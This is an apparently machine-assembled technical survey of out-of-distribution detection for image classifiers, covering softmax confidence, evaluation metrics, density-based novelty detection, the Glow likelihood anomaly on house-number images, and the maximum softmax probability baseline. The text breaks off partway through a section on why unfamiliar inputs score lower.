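# Out-of-distribution detection in neural networks: softmax baselines, temperature scaling and input perturbation

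## What the detector must decide and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. Inputs from that source are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes.

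An image classifier with ten classes (aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) computes one score per class and reports the class with the highest score. It has no score for "something else", so it labels a photograph of an apple as one of the ten, perhaps a frog. The network is working as trained. It learned to tell ten classes apart, on the premise that every later picture would come from the same source as the training pictures. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this premise the closed-world assumption. A detector is an extra step that flags the apple before anyone acts on the answer "frog".

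### From logits to a score

The ten raw numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a picture gets logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for truck.

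Raising the cat logit from 4 to 5 increases the cat probability to 0.936. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of the overconfidence of classifiers to the fast growth of the exponential, which lets a small addition to a logit change the output a lot. Subtracting 10 from all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. The softmax therefore keeps the gaps between the logits but discards their overall level, which is a drawback when the aim is to detect a picture that resembles none of the classes.

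A detector boils the network's output down to one number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability itself, 0.844 for the cat picture. ODIN, a detector that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, adjusts that probability before the comparison. In both, a high score means "familiar" and a low one raises the flag. A threshold of 0.9 would flag the cat picture, and a threshold of 0.8 would let it through. (Some authors flip the sign, so that a high score means "strange". Nothing else changes.)

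### What counts as out-of-distribution

"A different source" is vague. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a shared benchmark for these methods, found no formal definition in earlier work and wrote one. It concerns pairs of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. A distribution is OOD relative to the ID one if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $R$ of such pairs with

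$$\iint_R p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \iint_R p_{\mathrm{ID}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

A source counts as OOD if, for any share of its data short of all of it, there is a region that contains that share and where ID data never fall. For example, if the training dataset contains only animals, the pair "car picture, label car" has density zero under the training distribution. Under this strict test, a source does not qualify if half of what it produces could equally have come from the training source, because a region free of ID data can then hold at most the other half.

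Zhang and colleagues count an image as ID if its correct label is among the known classes. Dog photographs blurred far beyond anything in the training set are therefore ID, although the definition, taken literally, would make them OOD. In practice, then, whether an image counts as OOD depends mostly on its correct label.

The apple and the blurry dog are examples of the two kinds of change that matter here. A semantic shift introduces a new class, while a covariate shift changes how the known classes look, through blur, noise or a switch from photographs to cartoons. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a model cannot correctly label an input from a new class. A cat-dog classifier has no correct label for an aeroplane, but it can still label a blurred dog correctly, and ideally it should.

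Mathematical definitions of this split do not quite agree. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the relation of label to input, $P(C \mid X)$, stays the same. They define semantic shift as the reverse, a change in $P(C \mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays the same. Yang and colleagues say that a shift in the labels also shifts the inputs. Their version fits the experiments better, because a test set with apples in it contains different pictures from one without. Many test sets mix both kinds of shift. Wang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on ImageNet and tested on Places, a collection of scene photographs, where the classes and the look of the pictures change together.

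Most researchers think a detector should flag new classes, not covariate shift. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where it may be sensible to refuse any input that deviates from the training data.

The same few image collections turn up in nearly every experiment:

- MNIST: greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
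- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten and a hundred classes, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.
- SVHN: digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers.
- Tiny ImageNet: a 200-class subset of ImageNet, which experimenters crop or shrink to the size of CIFAR images.
- LSUN: photographs of scenes, with ten kinds of scene in the test set.
- ImageNet: in its usual form, 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

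Whether a dataset is OOD depends on the training data. CIFAR-100, for example, is the training set in some experiments and the OOD test set in others. Researchers also need to remove overlaps between the two sets. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images because they showed things that CIFAR also contains.

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the known classes, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from them. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, since both show objects, and put MNIST and SVHN among the far sets. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to group test sets by meaning, so they grouped them by how well existing detectors did on them, which makes near-OOD sets harder partly by definition.

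Older and neighbouring fields study much of this under other names. Novelty detection identifies new inputs without sorting the familiar ones into classes. Open-set recognition involves both detecting new inputs and classifying familiar ones. Yang and colleagues regard it as the same problem as OOD detection, but with different benchmarking practices. Open-set researchers usually split the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers bring in a second dataset.

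### Strange inputs, wrong answers and calibration

People use the largest softmax probability for three different jobs, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

OOD detection means deciding whether an input belongs to any known class, while error detection means deciding whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat these as separate problems, and the correct decisions differ when the classifier mislabels an ordinary input from a known class. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. If it labels a normal picture of a bear as an ape, an error detector should flag the picture, but an OOD benchmark gives credit for not flagging it. Both kinds of detector should flag a picture of a meerkat, because neither available label is right.

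Jaeger and colleagues object that researchers justify OOD detection as protection against wrong answers, but then score it against an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on whether the classifier was right. They would instead use the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds (the area under the risk-coverage curve). Their objection is fair where wrong answers lose money or harm someone's health. It has less force when the goal is to detect something new, such as a species missing from the catalogue.

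Calibration is about whether stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence in it,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

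The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. If 70 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct, and 60 of another 100 with confidence 0.6 are correct, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the error is 0.05.

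A classifier can be well calibrated without being a good detector, and vice versa. If it gives every picture a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot distinguish one picture from another. Halving all the confidences of a well-calibrated classifier ruins its calibration but preserves the order of the pictures, which is all a detector needs. Guo and colleagues also assume that test data come from the training distribution. On apples, which belong to none of its classes, the classifier is always wrong, so a confidence of 0.8 no longer means 80% accuracy.

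### Ten scores, several measures

Suppose we want to evaluate a detector that gives five ID pictures the scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.45, and five OOD pictures the scores 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Four of the ID pictures score higher than every OOD picture, but the fifth, perhaps a dog half hidden by a fence, scores lower than all but one of them.

Zhang and colleagues offer a formal answer called open space risk, which is the OOD share accepted divided by the sum of the OOD and ID shares accepted. With a threshold of 0.45, the risk is 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.90, it is zero. But the risk is also zero for a detector that accepts only the picture at 0.99 and rejects the other four ID pictures, which may be why hardly anyone reports this measure.

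The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. One class, ID or OOD, counts as "positive". The curve plots the share of positives that the detector correctly identifies against the share of negatives that it mistakes for positives, as the threshold sweeps through all its values. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) spells out the equivalence that makes the area easy to compute. With high scores meaning "familiar", it is

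$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\mathrm{ID}} > s_{\mathrm{OOD}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\mathrm{ID}} = s_{\mathrm{OOD}}),$$

the chance that a random ID input outscores a random OOD input, with ties counting half. The ten pictures make 25 pairs. Each of the top four ID pictures beats all five OOD pictures, and the one at 0.45 beats only the one at 0.40. That is 21 pairs out of 25, or 84%, where guessing gets 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested a rough scale, "debatable" by their own account, on which anything from 80% to 90% is good.

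FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at a single threshold, and papers differ on which class counts as positive. Liang and colleagues count ID as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. With only five ID pictures, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%. This lowers the threshold to 0.45, where the detector also accepts four of the five OOD pictures, so FPR95 is 80%. Zhang and colleagues, in OpenOOD, count OOD as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags. To catch all five OOD pictures, the detector must flag everything that scores up to 0.85, including one ID picture, so FPR95 is 20%.

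The same ten scores therefore yield an FPR95 of 80% or 20%, depending on which class counts as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warned about this mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and noted that some papers never state which class is positive. Papers still differ, as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID as positive, while *MorphSNN* (2026) counts OOD.

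| | ID is positive | OOD is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | accepts 95% of ID inputs | catches 95% of OOD inputs |
| Meaning of FPR95 | share of OOD inputs accepted | share of ID inputs flagged |
| FPR95 in the example | 80% | 20% |
| AUROC in the example | 84% | 84% |
| Precision-recall area in the example | 91% | 81% |
| Followed by | Liang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |

Liang and colleagues' version has a practical advantage because its threshold depends only on ID data, which the classifier's operator already has. The OpenOOD threshold changes with the OOD test set, and no operator can know in advance which OOD inputs will arrive.

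The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how common OOD inputs are. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. Suppose the detector flags the ten pictures one at a time, starting from the lowest score. The first, at 0.40, is OOD, so precision is 1. The second, at 0.45, is ID and therefore a false alarm. The next four are OOD, and they bring precision to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. Precision at the five OOD pictures averages 0.81.

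If each ID picture is copied ten times, so that ID pictures outnumber OOD ones ten to one, the AUROC is still 84%. The precision-recall area falls from 81% to 40%, because the single low-scoring ID picture has become ten false alarms. A detector that guessed at random would also drop, from about 50% to 9%, since its area roughly equals the share of positives. *What Information Matters?* (2026) argues for reporting the precision-recall area because AUROC can look too good when OOD inputs are rare.

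### Where to put the threshold

AUROC doesn't show an operator where to set the threshold. Dividing all ten scores by 100 leaves the AUROC at 84%, but a threshold of 0.9 chosen beforehand would then flag every picture. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that even a perfect AUROC means only that at least one threshold separates ID pictures from OOD ones. A detector that scores ID pictures above 0.9 and OOD pictures below 0.1 gets 100%, but so does one that scores them at 0.502 and 0.501, which would be hard to use because the threshold must fall within that narrow gap. The researchers propose averaging the two error rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which rewards wide separation, though they concede that rescaling the scores changes the result.

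A deployed detector works at one threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for reinforcement learning agents, found that how well a detector ranks inputs, its false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold and its delay before an alarm do not always improve together, so whoever deploys it has to decide which matters most.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using a single threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of CIFAR-10 test images. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images, 11.4% of LSUN images and 50.9% of the house-number images in SVHN. OpenOOD places SVHN in its far group, which is supposed to be easy to detect, and ODIN's AUROC on it was 89.9%.

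## Density-based novelty detection and its failure on images

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) wrote that industry held back from neural networks largely because it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important source of errors. His application was monitoring oil flow in pipelines, which carry a mixture of oil, water and gas that instruments have to measure from outside (*Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines*, 1995).

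Bishop proposed a quantitative measure of novelty, studied how it relates to the reliability of the network's outputs, and demonstrated it on the pipeline problem. The recipe that later researchers took from him has two steps. Fit a model of the density $p(x)$ to the training inputs, ignoring their labels. Then refuse to predict for any new input with

$$p(x) < \kappa,$$

where the operator picks the threshold $\kappa$, for example so that 95% of held-out ordinary readings pass. Where the density is low, the network probably saw too few examples to learn a reliable answer.

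A statistical argument supports this. If both densities were known, no detector could catch more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate than one that thresholds the ratio $p_{\mathrm{ID}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x)$. Nobody knows $p_{\mathrm{OOD}}$, but if novel inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space, it is a constant, and thresholding the ratio is equivalent to thresholding $p_{\mathrm{ID}}$ alone. Much of the later trouble with images comes from this assumption of uniformity.

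### Chow's rule refuses a different kind of input

Chow published a rule in 1970 for when a classifier should refuse to answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a refusal has a loss of $c$ and a right answer has no loss. If the most probable class has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so refusing is better whenever $p < 1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two classes and $c = 0.2$. The classifier then answers if either class has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

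Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, explains that this works because most errors occur where the classes overlap, which is where the largest class probability is low. In a tumour screening system, it may be better to pass those doubtful images to a human expert. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and a separate threshold for each class can do better.

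Even with perfect probabilities, Chow's rule does not look for novelty. Take a single reading $x$ and two equally common classes, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of variance 1, centred on $-1$ and $+1$. The formula that Bishop derives for two such classes gives

$$P(\text{upper class} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

At $x = 0$ the probability is 0.5, so with $c = 0.2$ the rule rejects the reading, as it does everywhere between about $-0.69$ and $0.69$. At $x = 10$ the probability exceeds 0.99999999, so the rule accepts the reading. A density threshold would do the opposite, accepting the ambiguous reading at zero and rejecting the one at ten, because the density of the training data is 0.24 at zero and about $5 \times 10^{-19}$ at ten.

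Neither decision is a mistake. A reading of zero is familiar but hard to classify. A reading of ten would belong to the upper class if it belonged to either, but the probability does not measure whether it belongs to either.

### Densities, distances and boundaries

Methods of novelty detection differ in what they estimate. Probabilistic methods estimate the density of the training data. Distance-based methods measure how far a new input lies from that data, and domain-based methods draw a boundary around it without modelling how it is spread inside. (Two further families judge an input by how badly a model reconstructs it, or by how much it changes the information content of a dataset.)

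The classic probabilistic method is the kernel density estimate, also known as the Parzen window. It places a small bump, usually a Gaussian of width $h$, on each of the $N$ training points and averages them. For inputs with $d$ measurements,

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_n\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

With three training readings of 1, 2 and 3 and a width of $h = 0.5$, the estimated density is 0.34 at a new reading of 2 and 0.00009 at a reading of 5. Any sensible threshold separates them, but the result depends heavily on the width. At $h = 0.05$ the bumps are so narrow that the density at 2.5, midway between two training readings, is practically zero, and the detector flags it. A very wide bump makes distant readings pass as familiar.

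Storing every training point takes a lot of memory, so some designers fitted a mixture of a few broader Gaussians instead. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, grew such a mixture step by step from examples of a system's normal states and used it to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording. They reused the threshold from training as the novelty threshold, which left fewer numbers to set by hand. *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* combined ideas from kernel estimates and mixtures for a NASA task in which the classifier had to reject kinds of faults it had not been trained on.

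A nearest-neighbour detector uses an input's distance to the closest training point, without estimating a density. Using the $k$-th closest point instead prevents one stray training point from making a whole region look familiar. In the example above, the reading of 5 has a nearest-neighbour distance of 2 and the reading of 2.5 has a distance of 0.5. When inputs combine several measurements, the distance depends on their units. Changing one measurement from metres to millimetres multiplies its contribution by a thousand, so users normally rescale the measurements first.

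The one-class support vector machine is a boundary method. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a simple region such that a new point from the training source falls outside it with a probability of at most $\nu$, which the user chooses in advance. The method maps each training point $x_i$ to a vector $\phi(x_i)$ in a space with many more dimensions, and looks for a flat surface there that separates the points from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

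$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_i \xi_i - \rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0.$$

Here $w$ sets the direction of the surface and $\rho$ sets its offset from the origin. A positive $\xi_i$ means that training point $i$ lies on the wrong side, and a small $\nu$ penalizes such points heavily. With 1,000 readings and $\nu = 0.05$, at most 50 of them lie outside.

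The user never has to compute $\phi$. The solution depends only on a kernel $k(x_i, x)$, a measure of similarity between two inputs, and the detector accepts $x$ when

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) \ge \rho.$$

Most of the weights $\alpha_i$ are usually zero, so the detector stores only the points on or outside the boundary. This approach is appealing because a detector needs only the edge of the familiar region, which is easier to estimate than a full density. The two approaches are still closely related. At $\nu = 1$ every weight equals $1/N$, and with a Gaussian kernel the sum is then a Parzen estimate, up to a constant factor.

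### What changes in 3,072 dimensions

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has three values per pixel, or 3,072 in total. All of the methods above have difficulty with inputs of that size.

One problem is that the data become sparse as the number of measurements grows. If we divide the range of each measurement into ten intervals, three measurements make 1,000 cells, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would put an average of 50 in each. Twelve measurements make a trillion cells. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 measurements, which make $10^{3072}$ cells, so almost every cell is empty, including those where ordinary new pictures will land.

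Distances between inputs also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the numbers in each input are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. With two numbers per input, the distance between two random samples averages 1.77 with a standard deviation of 0.93, so some pairs are close together and others far apart. With 3,072 numbers, the average is 78.4 and the standard deviation about 1. Among 50,000 other samples, the nearest to a given sample is about 75 away and the farthest about 82, so being the nearest hardly means anything. The effect is weaker in real images, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and the data vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

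The third difficulty is with the density threshold itself, and it would remain even if the density were known exactly. In the same Gaussian, the density at distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it is highest at the centre, where all 3,072 numbers are zero. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so its distance is close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly every sample lies in a thin shell between 53 and 58 from the centre, and the chance of one closer than 50 is below one in a trillion.

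Volume explains the apparent contradiction. The volume at distance $r$ grows as $r^{3071}$, and near the centre this growth outweighs the fall in density. The centre is about $10^{667}$ times as dense as the shell, but it has almost no volume. Coin tosses behave similarly. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but 1,000 tosses will almost always give roughly 600 heads. Statisticians call the outcomes that actually occur the "typical set". For the coin, these are the sequences with about 600 heads, and for the Gaussian, they are the points in the shell.

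A detector that rejects low-density inputs accepts the centre of the distribution and gives it the highest score. If the inputs are pixel values measured from mid-grey, the centre is a blank grey image.

### Higher likelihood for house numbers than for the training data

By the late 2010s, researchers could fit densities to whole pictures with deep generative models, networks that learn to produce new pictures like those in the training set. Many expected Bishop's method to finally work. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, a model that computes the exact density of any picture.

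Glow is a "flow": a reversible network $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a list of equally many numbers $z = f(x)$, trained so that these follow a simple Gaussian. The density of the picture then follows from the change-of-variables formula,

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

in which the last term, the volume term, corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around the picture. The researchers trained Glow on one dataset and measured the likelihood (the density that the model assigns) of test pictures from that dataset and from another. They reported it in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the picture. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. FashionMNIST, one of the training sets, consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

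| Glow trained on | Test pictures | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN (house numbers) than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture over 3,072 dimensions. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods had shifted upwards, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. Models trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to new pictures from their own datasets. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, showed the same pattern on both pairs of datasets tested. However, a Glow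 trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

Nalisnick and colleagues then suspected that the volume term was the cause, because SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the Gaussian term but much higher on the volume term. They built a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image, but SVHN still scored higher overall. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN scored higher throughout training.

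Their explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but those of SVHN vary less. When the means are equal, a second-order approximation to the difference in average log-likelihood leaves only the variances and the curvature of the model's log-density. For the constant-volume Glow it reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right].$$

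The three numbers are the amounts by which the variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in each colour channel, summed over all pixels. The $\alpha$ values depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its Gaussian. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network's weights are. It also correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the model trained on CIFAR-10.

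This is the same effect as in the Gaussian shell. SVHN has about 82% of the total pixel variance of CIFAR-10. Scaling the toy Gaussian's variance to match moves its shell from 55.4 to 50.3, seven spreads further in, where every sample has a higher density than almost any genuine one. But the toy gains only 0.13 bits per dimension, against the 1.075 that the researchers measured, so pixel variance alone explains the direction of the effect better than its size. The rest probably comes from the smoothness of house-number pictures, which makes them easy to predict for a model that has learned how neighbouring pixels relate. The formula is also a local approximation, which Nalisnick and colleagues themselves call crude, and it does not cover the ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies. More broadly, they concluded that the models seem to capture "low-level statistics rather than high-level semantics".

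### Typicality, likelihood ratios and the choice of coordinates

An alternative to testing for high density is to test whether an input's density is typical. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that ID inputs should lie in the model's typical set and need not lie where the density peaks. Their test compares the likelihood of new inputs with the range of likelihoods for ID data, so it can flag inputs whose likelihood is too high. It works with any model whose likelihood can be computed or closely approximated, and it detected the OOD data in several of the hard cases from the earlier paper.

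The test still reduces an image to one number, and strange inputs can produce a typical value. In the toy Gaussian, the point whose first coordinate is 55.4 and whose other 3,071 coordinates are zero lies on the shell and has a typical density, though no sample would ever look like it.

Another approach replaces the constant denominator in the ratio $p_{\mathrm{ID}}/p_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ with a more realistic density from a second generative model. This model is trained, for instance on corrupted copies of the training images, to capture what most images have in common, such as smooth surfaces and moderate contrast. Dividing the first model's likelihood by the second's cancels the advantage of smooth images, since they score well under both.

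The figures for Glow show why this can work. SVHN house-number images average 2.389 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model but 2.057 under a model trained on SVHN, so comparing the two would correctly assign the average SVHN image to SVHN. But training the second model requires SVHN images. Without them, it has to be based on a guess about what OOD inputs will look like, and the detector's performance depends on how good that guess is.

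A more basic objection is that density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a machine records waiting times $t$ in seconds, with density $e^{-t}$. The density is 0.905 at 0.1 seconds and 0.050 at 3 seconds, so the longer wait counts as more novel. If the machine records the logarithm of the time instead, the change-of-variables formula gives a density of $t\,e^{-t}$, which is 0.090 for the short wait and 0.149 for the long one. The shorter wait now counts as more novel, even though the waits are the same and the model is exact in both cases.

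In Glow, the choice of coordinates changes which images have the higher density. House numbers have a higher density than CIFAR-10 images in pixel coordinates, but a slightly lower one in the model's own coordinates $z$, without the volume term. Using a density threshold means assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly, which also depends on the coordinates. Typicality tests have the same problem because they also start from the density. Likelihood ratios avoid it because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

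### From densities to classifier outputs

Researchers had begun to use the outputs of trained classifiers before these results appeared in 2018. Hendrycks and Gimpel published their softmax baseline in 2016, and Liang and colleagues published ODIN in 2017. Nalisnick and colleagues recall that a workshop panel was still discussing density models as a safeguard that year. The 2018 findings made density models, the main alternative to classifier outputs, much less attractive. Work on generative models has continued, and Li and colleagues tested them again in 2025.

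Using a classifier to score inputs has practical advantages. The operator already has one, so there is no second model to train. The classifier reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to ten logits, and it has learned from labels which differences separate a cat from a truck. A generative model has no labels to learn from, and smooth backgrounds can account for most of the likelihood it assigns to an image.

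Class probabilities also avoid the problem with coordinates. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid C_k)\,P(C_k)}{p(x)},$$

which is a ratio of densities, so rewriting the data leaves it unchanged. But the division by $p(x)$ also removes the quantity that the density threshold relied on. A detector that thresholds the largest of these probabilities is applying Chow's rule, which in the two-class example answered with near certainty at $x = 10$.

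## Maximum softmax probability as a baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel knew in 2016 that a softmax probability can be high for an input that makes no sense, and they tested whether it was useful anyway. For both error detection and OOD detection, they used the probability of the predicted class,

$$s(x) = \max_i p_i(x),$$

which researchers now call the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. They concluded that this probability, "viewed in isolation", can mislead, but that it tends to be lower for wrong answers and OOD inputs than for correct answers. They offered it as a baseline for others to beat, and Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, a comparison of uncertainty methods, still call it a reference point.

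*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had already shown that a network can assign high softmax confidence to meaningless pictures. The search for these pictures started from random ones, altered them at random and kept the alterations that raised the network's confidence in some class. In under 50 rounds, it produced patterns that an MNIST classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Retraining the classifier to put such patterns in a separate class did not help, because the same search found new ones. Since the search selected pictures for high confidence, these results don't show how often an ordinary unfamiliar picture gets a high score.

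### Why 91% confidence on noise still allows detection

Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise to an MNIST classifier that mislabelled only 1.69% of real test digits. Its mean confidence on the noise was 91%, even though none of the images were digits, so that confidence can't be read as the probability that a label is correct. The maximum softmax probability could still be used to separate noise from digits, with an AUROC of 90%.

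The two figures are compatible because real digits score even higher. Suppose a typical digit scores 0.999 and a typical noise picture 0.91. Both scores look nearly certain, but AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Raising every score to the twentieth power would turn these two into 0.98 and 0.15, which look far more sensible, without changing the AUROC.

Taking the softmax probabilities at face value leads to a poor threshold. The noise pictures have a mean score of 0.91, so at least 82% of them must score above 0.5, and an operator who flags everything below 0.5 would miss most of them. Setting the threshold from the scores of real digits avoids this.

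In the CIFAR experiments, mean confidence on Gaussian noise was 77% for both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, but the AUROC was 97% for the first and 88% for the second. This is probably because a classifier with 100 classes is less confident on its own test images, so a score of 77% is less unusual.

Better calibration does not necessarily make confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several training methods that bring confidence closer to accuracy. One of them, focal loss, gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies easily. It cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7%, but the AUROC for detecting wrong answers fell from 84.9% to 84.6%. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards targets slightly below 100%,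 lowered that AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 81.4%. Zhu and colleagues argue that these methods also lower the confidence of correct answers, which removes information about which pictures were easy.

### Why unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower

Nothing in the training of an ordinary classifier tells it to be less confident about noise or letters. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, looked for the reason in the network's last hidden layer. If $z$ is the list of activations there and $w_i$ the list of weights for class $i$, the logit (leaving out a constant) is

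$$z_i = w_i \cdot z = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two. Training keeps the features that tell the known classes apart and filters out most of the rest. An unfamiliar picture usually contains few of these features, or contains them in odd combinations. Its activations are therefore weak, which makes $\lVert z\rVert$ small, or they line up badly with every class, which makes all the cosines small.

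Weak activations shrink all the logits together. For the earlier cat picture, halving the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 2, 1 and 0.5 lowers the largest probability from 0.844 to 0.629.

In the two-class example with a single reading, confidence rose towards certainty as the reading moved away from the data. Pearce and colleagues think such examples mislead people about images. An extreme reading is a magnified version of an ordinary one, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. A single number also gives a network no features to extract. To test the filtering idea, they generated about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels and selected those a digit classifier was most confident about. These patterns were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the right digits.

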